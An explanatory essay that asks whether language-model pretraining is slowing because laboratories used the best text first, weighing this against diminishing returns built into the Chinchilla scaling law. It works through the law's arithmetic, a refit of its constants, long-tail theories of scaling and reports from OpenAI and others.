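# Is pretraining slowing because the best text has been used up?

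## How language models learn from text, and what diminishing returns can mean

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books, news and computer code. Later stages train it to follow instructions and work through problems.

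For several years, laboratories improved their models mainly by making pretraining runs larger. The gains shrank as the runs grew, and each further improvement required many times more text and computation than the last. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that laboratories used the best text first, so models learn less from the text added now. Another is that gains shrink whenever a model learns from more text, and would do so even if every page were equally good. Others think the limit was always the cost of computation, not text. Comparing these views requires a few definitions and one formula.

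### Predicting the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position in a document, the language model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. If it gave a low probability to the token that actually comes next, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise that probability. Almost any text can serve as training material, because the right answer is already in the document and nobody has to label it.

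Researchers score a trained model by its loss, and a lower loss is better. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30 nats. Researchers average the loss over held-out text, which is text the model did not train on.

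Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), and the compute (C), counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for adjusting the model. Compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling the text doubles the compute if the model stays the same size.

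An epoch is one complete pass over a dataset. Training for four epochs on a trillion unique tokens means processing four trillion tokens, but after enough repetition, a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one.

### The Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth power law as parameters, text or compute grow. Under such a law, each doubling of the input reduces the loss by the same percentage, however large the input already is. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by 5%. They concluded that a laboratory with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and only a little for more text.

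Two years later a team at DeepMind overturned that advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To check this they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test; on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against 60.0%. The formula that the team fitted to its runs now carries the model's name:

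L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

L, the loss at the end of training, is the sum of three terms. E, which the team put at 1.69 nats, is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can know in advance exactly which word a writer will choose. The term A / Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, with A at 406.4 and the exponent a at 0.34. The data term, B / Dᵇ, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, with B at 410.7 and b at 0.28. More text shrinks only the data term, so it cannot bring the loss below E or remove the extra loss from a model that is too small.

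For a fixed amount of compute, the best balance between N and D is about 20 tokens per parameter. Most laboratories now train on far more tokens than that. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they overtrain deliberately, to get a small model that is cheap to run. Lecture slides from UC Berkeley's *Pre-training (Advanced Topics)* (2026) list a Llama 3 model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 tokens per parameter. Overtraining therefore requires far more text than a model of the same size would need at 20 tokens per parameter.

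The Chinchilla form is still the usual starting point for planning a training run, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). But researchers have not settled why loss should follow a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out.

### A run of 150 trillion tokens

Suppose a laboratory has 15 trillion tokens of good text, about what Meta used for Llama 3, and plans to train a model on 150 trillion. In the most favourable case, it can find the other 135 trillion, and they are new and exactly as good as the first 15 trillion.

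With the published constants, D raised to the power 0.28 is about 2,566 at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the data term is 410.7 divided by 2,566, or 0.160 nats. Ten times the text multiplies the divisor by 1.91, so the data term falls to 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and to 0.044 at 150 trillion. The first tenfold increase lowers the data term by 0.076 nats and the second by 0.040, about half as much, even though the quality of the text has not changed.

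The drop is far steeper per token. The earlier step added 13.5 trillion tokens and the later one adds 135 trillion, so the average added token now lowers the loss about one nineteenth as much as before. The new text in this example is identical in quality to the old, but an engineer who looked only at how little it contributed could easily conclude that it was poor.

The whole formula gives a similar result. If the laboratory keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, its model grows from 750 billion to 7.5 trillion parameters and its compute increases a hundredfold. The predicted loss falls from 1.81 to 1.75 nats, or about 3%.

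These constants need a correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also found that the team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. The refit puts E at 1.82, B at about 2,085 and b at 0.366. These values imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is consistent with the team's other two methods and the model it built, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

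| Training tokens | Data term, published constants | Same, exponent not rounded | Data term, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 0.160 nats | 0.139 nats | 0.073 nats |
| 15 trillion | 0.084 nats | 0.072 nats | 0.032 nats |
| 150 trillion | 0.044 nats | 0.038 nats | 0.014 nats |

Returns shrink faster with the refitted constants than with the published ones. Each tenfold increase gains a little over two fifths as much as the one before, and the last gains only 0.018 nats, less than half of what the published constants give. The refit is probably closer to the truth, but it is not precise either, because B has a standard error of nearly 1,300.

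All of these figures are extrapolations. The largest runs used to fit the formula had about 500 billion tokens; 15 trillion is 30 times that, and 150 trillion is 300 times. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty in extrapolating this far, and saw signs that the best balance between model size and text shifts as compute grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the error band widens with distance from the fitted runs, and that a change in the kind of data can alter the curve itself.

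A recent test shows how large the errors can be. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted a Chinchilla law to the 81 smaller runs in a set from a project called Delphi, then used it to predict seven larger ones, the biggest with 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.149 nats on average, nearly four times the 0.040 nats that the laboratory in the example hopes to gain. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by only 0.018 nats, so good forecasts are possible, but the plain formula does not guarantee one. Part of the error may arise because the formula treats the effects of model size and amount of text as separate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the two interact, and on one large set of runs it more than halved the error of predictions for larger amounts of text.

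The example is therefore a useful baseline but a poor forecast. We don't know whether a tenfold increase in equally good text lowers the loss by 0.040 nats or 0.018, but any power law of this kind implies that it helps much less than the previous tenfold increase.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People who report diminishing returns in pretraining can mean quite different things, and they often talk past each other as a result.

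They may mean only the slowing that the law predicts. The economist Scott Sumner had something like this in mind in *the importance of diminishing returns*, a November 2024 blog post on Econlib. He imagined someone who has read and understood ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more. Sumner said that person would not know ten times as much economics, and doubted they would know even twice as much. All the books in his example are good. In the comments, the writer Gwern agreed and said nobody in the field should have been surprised, since returns had diminished from the start and researchers had used the measured rate to design their models. Worse text cannot explain the slowing in the DeepMind fit either, because the team drew the text for its small and large runs from the same mixture of sources.

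In a short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern instead reserves the phrase for results "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws". Suppose that the laboratory finishes its run of 150 trillion tokens and finds a data term of 0.060 nats, 0.016 higher than the 0.044 the formula predicted. Its 150 trillion tokens reduced the loss only as much as about 50 trillion fresh, good ones would have, so researchers would say that the run had 50 trillion effective tokens. If laboratories have used up the best text, we should see shortfalls like this one.

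But a shortfall can have other causes, and outsiders can rarely tell which one applies. Sumner was writing about a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion internally, had disappointed the company, and that other laboratories had similar trouble. Gwern replied in the Econlib thread with a list of what such rumours might mean. Training might have become unstable, the model might have learned to predict text less well than it should have, or the run might have been too small. Earlier generations of GPT had each used something like a hundred times the compute of the one before, so a model with only ten times as much ought to look like a modest improvement. Only the failure to predict text as well as expected is a shortfall against the law, and even that could come from the training method rather than the text.

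The last two items on his list concern practical value. A model might match the text prediction performance that the law predicts but do no better on benchmarks, or it might do better on benchmarks without its users noticing a difference. In either case the law would still hold, but each tenfold increase in compute would be worth less to whoever pays for it. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the scaling laws still hold while laboratories lose the ability to profit from them by rapidly enlarging pretraining. The costs grow quickly, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, according to his calculations in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

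The evidence is mixed on how well loss predicts a model's usefulness. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that for small models, of up to 600 million parameters, loss on held-out text was enough to predict performance on other tasks, whatever the training settings. But the UC Berkeley slides cite a study by Lourie and colleagues in which only 18 of 46 individual tasks improved predictably with scale.

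A model's practical value can also grow faster than its loss improves. Ord allowed for this in *The Scaling Paradox*, since financial returns need not follow technical measures, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism. If a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it has even odds of finishing a task of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% would look trivial on a test of single questions, but it doubles that length from about 34 steps to 69. At 99.9%, the length is almost 700 steps.

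The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that a model never corrects itself. When Sinha and colleagues had open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters keep a running sum, nearly all got the first step right, but even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because the models made more errors when they could see their own earlier ones. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer. The experiment compared model sizes and did not vary the training text, so it does not measure how much the laboratory's extra 135 trillion tokens would help in practice. It does show that a flattening loss curve is not enough to conclude that usefulness is flattening too.

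### Old text, new text and quality

The same text can be used to train one model after another, so it is not used up the way fuel is. A laboratory normally trains each new large model from scratch, on the old text and the new text together. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on MassiveText, the same collection it had used for Gopher, in slightly different proportions. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but covered only 13% of the computer code. Public datasets also overlap, because C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM all come from one archive of web pages.

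So the laboratory's run of 150 trillion tokens will include the same 15 trillion good tokens again. Whether it used the best text first matters only for the 135 trillion tokens it must add, the marginal text. The data term should fall as in the table if that text is as good as the old, but the improvement will be smaller if it is worse. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected in 2022 that larger datasets would help only if their quality was high.

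Those public datasets come from Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download and that grows by about 20 terabytes of text a month. The C4 team, quoted in the UC Berkeley slides, found that this text was mainly gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. Their cleaning rules removed 90% of it and kept 175 billion tokens. Common Crawl also covers only part of the internet. Gwern pointed out in the Econlib thread that it leaves out Twitter completely, and that the few million books in training sets were a small part of the few hundred million he said Google Books had.

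Laboratories pick out the better pages with quality filters, which score each document and discard those below some threshold. OpenAI built an early one for GPT-3 by training a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a collection called WebText from raw Common Crawl. It then kept mostly the Common Crawl pages that resembled those three sources. WebText consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least three others had approved of.

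Other laboratories separate good text from bad differently, and no single measure of quality exists. Sang Michael Xie's essay *What is data quality?* discusses why. The value of a document depends partly on what the model is for, though most people would call a document good if it is well written, full of facts, or sets out its reasoning as a textbook does. The best collection for training a programming assistant would be a poor choice for a model meant for lawyers. A document's value also depends on what else is in the collection. Xie imagines that the highest-scoring page on the web has a million copies. A filter that took the million best pages would then return the same page a million times.

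The size of the training run also affects which text is good enough to use. Xie notes that teams with a small budget commonly set a stricter threshold because they can fill the whole run with their best material, while a larger run forces them to accept weaker text. He concludes that quality is a property of the process that produces a dataset, for a given model, budget and set of tasks, and cannot be judged one document at a time. The direct way to measure it is to train a model on the data and test the result. Hardly anyone could afford to do that twice with 150 trillion tokens, so laboratories judge text by small trial runs and classifier scores.

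## The view that the best text was used first

A laboratory that needs another 135 trillion tokens has to use text it previously left out, usually because a filter scored it as poor. If every laboratory works this way, each larger run must include a larger share of this text, and the model will learn less from it.

The worry is older than the reports of a slowdown. In *Will scaling work?*, a December 2023 debate between two invented characters, the one called Skeptic expects high-quality language data to run out in 2024.

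### What the scaling laws leave out

This view appears in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov predicted in a 2025 post, *Slowdown After 2028*, that the growth of training compute would slow sharply towards 2030 and that natural text would run out at about the same time. Part of his reasoning was that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need more text to make the best use of their compute. He estimated that such a model would need about 400 trillion tokens in 2026 and 1,400 trillion by 2028 or 2029.

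In the comments under *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader suspected that datasets of this size already repeat themselves in substance, since a model probably learns little from a second ten explanations of the Schrödinger equation after seeing the first ten. A reply said that new text keeps lowering the loss at the usual slow rate, even if it is unoriginal. Another comment asked what the model is learning if the added text is mostly poor, and guessed, in a parenthetical question and without evidence, that laboratories "must have used the highest quality data first". Another commenter answered that the usual scaling laws "are about IID samples from a fixed data distribution" and so do not capture this effect.

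Training documents are IID ("independent and identically distributed") when each one is a random draw from the same pool. DeepMind's runs for the Chinchilla law came close to this, since they all drew on one mixture of sources. The law therefore predicts what happens when a laboratory takes more text from the same pool, but not what happens when it uses up a good pool and moves on to a worse one.

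Other writers make the same restriction. *On AI Scaling* says the formula relates loss to the size of a dataset "of a fixed quality". According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), clear scaling laws exist only for model size, the amount of text from a fixed distribution, and the loss on held-out text of the same kind, though people apply the idea far more widely. The LessWrong questioner called this a key flaw and wondered why so few people discussed it. Researchers have since begun to study how text quality affects scaling laws, but *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the effect as poorly understood.

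A laboratory can avoid the problem by mixing the text for the large run first, then drawing the text for its small trial runs from that mixture at random. The forecast should then be about right, but only because the trial runs also include the poorer text. At every size, models trained on the diluted mixture would have a higher loss on good held-out text than models trained on the best text. A run that meets its forecast therefore doesn't prove that the text is as good as it used to be. If the laboratory instead fits its scaling law to small runs on its best text, the large run will miss the forecast even though nothing went wrong in training.

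### When the law holds but each increase is worth less

In Toby Ord's version of the view, the scaling laws may well still hold, perhaps without even a kink in the curve. But he believes that laboratories are increasing their pretraining compute more slowly, and that each tenfold increase brings less practical value. He suggests the value may have fallen because laboratories have already trained on all the books, which would leave only marginal gains from Reddit comments and similar text.

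Ord offers this only as a possibility. He points to very large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that disappointed their makers or won little acclaim for their size, but this could have happened for reasons other than the quality of the remaining text. Gwern's remark that training sets held only a few million books also suggests that most books were still missing.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes how the value of further pretraining could fall while the scaling law still holds. A model learns the most common patterns in its training text first and the rare ones much later. In Common Crawl, the common patterns include the styles of internet forums, celebrity gossip and news, while difficult mathematics and AI research are rare. A weak model that gets better at predicting web pages also gets better at arithmetic and simple code, because it is still learning things that all of these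 share. At larger scales, most of the improvement is in predicting web pages. According to the essay, further training on Common Crawl should keep improving a model's high-level mathematics, but extremely slowly.

The essay proposes changing the training text so that most of it is the kind of writing a laboratory wants from its model. A much smaller model can then learn the desired skills from much less data. The essay attributes a large part of recent years' progress to better text, including small models that now outperform much larger ones from a few years ago. It describes much of this as a practitioner's impression. If it is right, though, training text has improved in the respect that matters most to laboratories, whereas the best-first view implies that it has got worse.

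The essay also warns against treating loss as a measure of quality, because text that is harder to predict can easily be less useful. Good models often have a lower loss on difficult mathematics than on a stranger's blog, since a proof follows a structure that the model can learn, while a blogger changes the subject unpredictably and mentions people who are not publicly known.

### What people at the laboratories said

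The view became popular largely because of a November 2024 article in The Information, in which Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote that improvements in OpenAI's GPT models were slowing. Their sources said that Orion, the company's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The reporters cited a "dwindling supply of high-quality text and other data" as a major factor (quoted in Digital Trends).

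The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that OpenAI researchers saw the shortage as one reason among others, and that the company set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder in response. Orion was better than its predecessor at language but not reliably better at programming, which would make sense if the added text was mostly general prose. But OpenAI also trained Orion partly on text generated by its earlier models, and one employee feared this would make Orion resemble them. Orion's results are therefore not a clean test of how much models can learn from the remaining human text.

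These accounts were anonymous, and people speaking on the record said otherwise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in June of that year that there was enough data and that the task was to learn more from less of it. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reported that he responded to the November stories by saying "There is no wall", and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought scaling would probably continue. Both men had a commercial interest in saying so, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Platformer also treated the shortage of good text as only one of several theories.

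The best-known statement came a month later from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company. He was speaking at the NeurIPS conference, where a paper he had co-written ten years earlier received an award, as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Sutskever told the audience that pretraining as they knew it would end because computing power was growing and data was not. "We have but one internet," he said, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. In The Verge's account, reposted by Jonathan Low (2024), he said the field had reached "peak data" but thought existing data could take AI further.

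Training does not use up text the way an engine uses up oil, but The Decoder suggested that Sutskever was probably concerned about the knowledge in the files, which copying does not increase. Either way, his argument was about the amount of text. Text can run out even if all of it is equally good, so his argument does not require laboratories to have used the best text first.

In April 2025, OpenAI staff discussed a related question, what limits pretraining, in a public conversation about GPT-4.5. The panel included Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining data, and Daniel Selsam, who worked on learning more from it, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*. One panelist said, "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce." Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* interpreted this to mean that good data had become the bottleneck. The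 panel expected future progress to come from many small gains in data efficiency, of 10% or 20% each.

This is better evidence than the anonymous reports, since these people had built the model. But they mostly blamed the learning method, which extracts far less from a page than a human reader does, and did not say that the newest pages were worse than the old. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the conversation, also records that scaling laws would "probably keep going for a long time". ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* states the claim about data more cautiously, as a limit "in certain aspects". Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was in line with what the company's scaling trends predicted. However, a forecast based on a diluted mixture would have hidden the decline.

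Testimony from 2026 describes a different shortage, of data on economically important skills. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he thought language models generalise poorly. He thinks this is because existing datasets barely cover most of those skills. He expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on collecting the missing data, and he would benefit from that spending because he is starting a business to produce it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* also describes an industry that pays people to carry out difficult tasks and record their work. Laboratories could not have used up this material early, because hardly anyone had written it down.

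The sources agree that laboratories want more good text than they have, but very few compare the text added in recent runs with the text the laboratories were already using.

### How much worse the added text would have to be

We can quantify this view by ranking all available text from best to worst and giving each token a worth between 0 and 1. A token worth 1 lowers the loss as much as a fresh token of good text, and a token worth 0 does not lower it at all. The sum of the worths is the number of effective tokens, which replaces D in the data term of the Chinchilla law.

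Take the laboratory from the earlier example, with 15 trillion good tokens and a plan to train on 150 trillion. With the published constants, its data term should fall from 0.084 nats to 0.044, a gain of 0.040. Now suppose the 135 trillion added tokens are worth only half a good token each:

Effective tokens = 15 + (135 × 0.5) = 82.5 trillion

That is 5.5 times the original 15 trillion. Raising 5.5 to the power 0.28 gives 1.61, and dividing 0.084 by 1.61 gives 0.052. The data term has fallen by 0.032 nats, about four fifths of the expected gain, even though the new text has lost half its value.

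If each added token is worth a tenth of a good one, the total is 15 + 13.5, or 28.5 trillion effective tokens, 1.9 times the original. The divisor is then only 1.20 and the data term is 0.070, so the gain is 0.014 nats, about a third of what the laboratory expected.

| Worth of each added token | Effective tokens | Data term | Gain | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 trillion | 0.044 nats | 0.040 nats | 100% |
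| 0.5 | 82.5 trillion | 0.052 nats | 0.032 nats | 80% |
| 0.2 | 42 trillion | 0.063 nats | 0.021 nats | 53% |
| 0.1 | 28.5 trillion | 0.070 nats | 0.014 nats | 35% |
| 0 | 15 trillion | 0.084 nats | 0 | 0% |

The choice of constants barely changes the shares. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 81% at a worth of one half and 37% at a worth of one tenth.

Poor text reduces the gain so little here because extra tokens already have a low value under the law. Each tenfold increase brings roughly half the gain of the one before. To matter as much as this slowing, falling quality would have to halve the gain again, and for that the added text would have to be worth less than about a fifth as much per token as the good text.

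The laboratory will probably enlarge its model as well, which would partly make up for the poorer text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the published constants predict a total improvement of 0.060 nats, a third of which comes from the larger model. If the added text is worth only a tenth as much, the total is still 0.034 nats. But the laboratory has to pay for the compute to process all 150 trillion tokens, even if the model learns little from most of them.

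The quality of real text would decline gradually rather than drop once to a new level. Suppose a token's value falls in inverse proportion to its rank, so that the token ranked 30 trillionth is worth half as much as a good one and the token ranked 150 trillionth is worth a tenth as much. The added 135 trillion tokens then come to 15 × ln(10), or 34.5 trillion effective tokens, and the run keeps about 60% of its expected gain. The next tenfold increase, to 1,500 trillion tokens, adds only another 34.5 trillion effective tokens and keeps about 40% of the gain that equally good text would have brought. A steady decline in quality would thus reduce the gains from the huge runs that Nesov projected for the end of the decade more than the gains from any run of 2024.

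Nobody has measured what text is worth across the whole range of quality, and its worth depends on the task. A token from a forum thread might be worth half a good token for predicting web text but almost nothing for proving theorems. So Ord's version could be right about a particular skill even if the overall loss stays close to its forecast. Some text may even make a model worse. One commenter under Nesov's post argued that adding bad new text can do more damage than repeating good text too often.

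### What the view has to establish

For falling quality to explain much of the slowdown, four things have to be true. It must be possible to rank text by quality, and laboratories must have used the best text first. The remaining text must be far worse than the text they used, and they must be unable to make up the difference by repeating or rewriting the good text.

Documents can be ranked by quality only in a limited sense. Xie gives each document a quality score, but only after fixing how the model is trained and evaluated. He suggests making the score less dependent on those choices by averaging over the training methods that practitioners use, and perhaps over the tasks too. That would give a general ranking, though not the right one for every laboratory.

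It is much less clear that laboratories used the best text first. GPT-3's filter shows that OpenAI already preferred what it considered good text in 2020. But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* reports that people began with Common Crawl because it was what they had, and became more careful later. Platformer noted in November 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and others had only recently begun to pay publishers for high-quality material. Both accounts suggest that laboratories took the cheapest and most convenient text first. Some of that text, such as Wikipedia, was excellent, but some of the best text was behind paywalls or in libraries.

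To explain a slowdown, the remaining text would have to be much worse than the text used first. In the calculation, text worth half as much reduces the run's gain by only a fifth.

The standard is harder to meet because a laboratory can train on the same text more than once. Nesov relied on a 2023 study in which about five passes over a dataset were almost as useful as five times as much fresh text. If that held for the laboratory's 15 trillion good tokens, five passes would be worth nearly 75 trillion fresh tokens and would give about three quarters of the expected gain. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, found that the usual ways of reusing a fixed dataset eventually lead to overfitting, in which the model gets worse on text it has not seen. It also found that much stronger regularization, which restrains the model's parameters, improved the results. A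 commenter under Nesov's post objected that the 2023 experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and suspected that much larger datasets already repeat so many of the same ideas that further passes would add little.

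## The view that diminishing returns are built into learning from text

In the earlier example, the laboratory's second tenfold increase in text lowered the data term only about half as much as the first, although every token was equally good. The Chinchilla formula describes this slowing but does not explain it. According to the rival view, the gains shrink because most of what a model could learn from text comes up very rarely, and they would shrink however much good text there was.

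### The long tail

The LessWrong commenter who pointed out that scaling laws assume a fixed pool of text also explained why returns diminish within such a pool. The world contains a huge number of rare kinds of things. Even after trillions of tokens, a model may know little about something that appears only once in a hundred billion. Once it has learned things that are about that rare, the next ones appear only once in a trillion. More text always helps because there is always something rarer to learn, but each rarer thing takes more text to find and is useful less often.

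Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, modeled this idea mathematically with about the simplest learner possible. It remembers the right answer for every item it has seen and fails on every other item, so its error rate is the chance that the next item is new. If there are 1,000 equally common items, the learner fails 37% of the time after 1,000 random draws and about 0.005% of the time after 10,000. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the curve for equally common items drops off sharply instead of declining slowly.

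Language models improve much more gradually than that. Hutter's learner also improves gradually if a few items are common and many are rare, like the words in a book. He calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning but believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

### Deriving the power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a similar model for neural networks. They suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that it either has a given piece or lacks it. One piece might be a fact, and another the ability to continue a numbered list. They rank the pieces from the most used to the least used and assume that the frequencies follow a power law:

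frequency of piece k ∝ 1 / k^(1 + a)

The number a determines how quickly the frequencies fall. If a is 0.4, the tenth piece appears about 1/25 as often as the first, and the hundredth about 1/630 as often.

Now suppose that the network learns a piece after seeing it a fixed number of times, say 100. The rarest piece it knows is then the one that has appeared exactly 100 times in its training text. With ten times as much text, it can learn pieces that are ten times rarer. But frequency falls faster than rank rises, so a piece that is ten times rarer is only 5.2 times further down the list. In general:

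pieces known ∝ D^(1 / (1 + a))

The network pays a fixed penalty each time it needs a piece it lacks. Its remaining loss is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of all the pieces it has not yet learned. Adding up the frequencies beyond a given rank gives another power law:

remaining loss ∝ 1 / (pieces known)^a

Putting the two results together gives the loss in terms of the amount of text:

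remaining loss ∝ 1 / D^(a / (1 + a))

If a is 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29, which is close to the data term's exponent of 0.28 in the Chinchilla formula.

| Amount of text | Pieces known | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 5.2× | 52% |
| 100× | 27× | 27% |
| 1,000× | 139× | 14% |

The model also explains why, in the earlier example, the average token added in the second tenfold increase lowered the loss about one nineteenth as much as one added in the first. With each tenfold increase, learning one more piece takes about 1.9 times as much text, and the new pieces appear a tenth as often. Each added token is therefore about one nineteenth as useful, even though the quality of the text is unchanged.

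The match with Chinchilla is weaker evidence than it looks. Michaud and colleagues set a to 0.4 in an artificial task, and nobody has measured that value in language. Other values of a give other exponents, so the model can reproduce almost any slow decline. For example, matching the data exponent of 0.366 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues would require setting a to about 0.58. The pieces also cannot simply be words, since word frequencies, as Hutter notes, correspond to an a of about zero, which would mean almost no improvement from more text.

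The result still holds under some changes to the assumptions. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel, but the data exponent is still a / (1 + a) under some conditions. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds the same relation between the amount of data and the number of items known for data generated by layers of nested rules, somewhat like a grammar.

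### Tests of the model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a task they had designed to fit it. A small network received 100 random bits and had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and their frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. The network learned each version fairly suddenly, mostly learning the common ones before the rare ones, and the average loss fell smoothly. The loss fell faster than predicted, with an exponent for training steps of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because the network needed fewer examples of the rare versions than the theory assumes.

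They then looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model had predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by how training on each one would change the model's parameters. They hoped that tokens in the same group would depend on the same skill. Some groups did seem to share one, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory implied for these models.

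Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in that slope at 0.2 or more, so *a* could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. The corresponding data exponents run from 0.04, which would mean almost no benefit from more data, to 0.31, slightly more than Chinchilla's. On the artificial task, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, their method gave about −1.1. The Pythia models also improved gradually on most tokens, over several model sizes. That fits the theory only if most predictions depend on many pieces at once, and the researchers say that their riskiest assumption is probably that the pieces are separate.

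The theory also links two measurable exponents. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size should equal a, and the exponent for text should be a / (1 + a), which is always smaller. DeepMind's published values come fairly close, since 0.34 for model size implies 0.25 for text and the team found 0.28. The corrected values from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues do not, since about 0.35 for model size implies 0.26 for text and the refit found about 0.37. Before that refit appeared, Michaud and colleagues had compared exponents from several studies and judged the results "too messy" to settle the matter.

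A stronger test supports a different mechanism. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue that more text lets a model use words further back in a document. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, so a model needs more text to distinguish longer links from noise. If the link weakened in exact proportion to distance, ten times the text would let the model use words about three times as far back. Each extension of the context also improves prediction of the next token by less than the one before.

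Cagnetta and colleagues measured how fast both effects fade in two collections, one of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one of Wikipedia articles. They predicted the data exponent from those two rates alone, and the prediction closely matched the results of training GPT-2-style and Llama-style models from scratch. They used trained models to estimate one of the rates, and both collections are tiny compared with the text used in a commercial run. Still, they calculated the exponent from the text, whereas anyone using the long-tail model has to choose a value for a.

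Loss may follow a power law even when the data has no long tail. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions the popular idea that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. According to Cagnetta and colleagues' summary of its results, the usual scaling appeared even with artificial data that had no power law, such as random walks on a network of points. However, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, used long-tailed word frequencies to derive a scaling law that closely matched experiments on real text, although their law concerns the size of the model, not the amount of text.

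These researchers disagree about why loss falls as it does, but in every account that deals with the amount of text, the gains shrink even though all the text comes from the same source. The evidence that diminishing returns are built in is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the long-tail explanation of them.

### What the view predicts and leaves out

If the view is right, the loss that more text can remove should fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the amount of text grows. The line should stay straight when a laboratory runs out of its best pages, because the derivation does not depend on the quality of the pages. If the line flattened at that point, built-in diminishing returns could not be the whole explanation.

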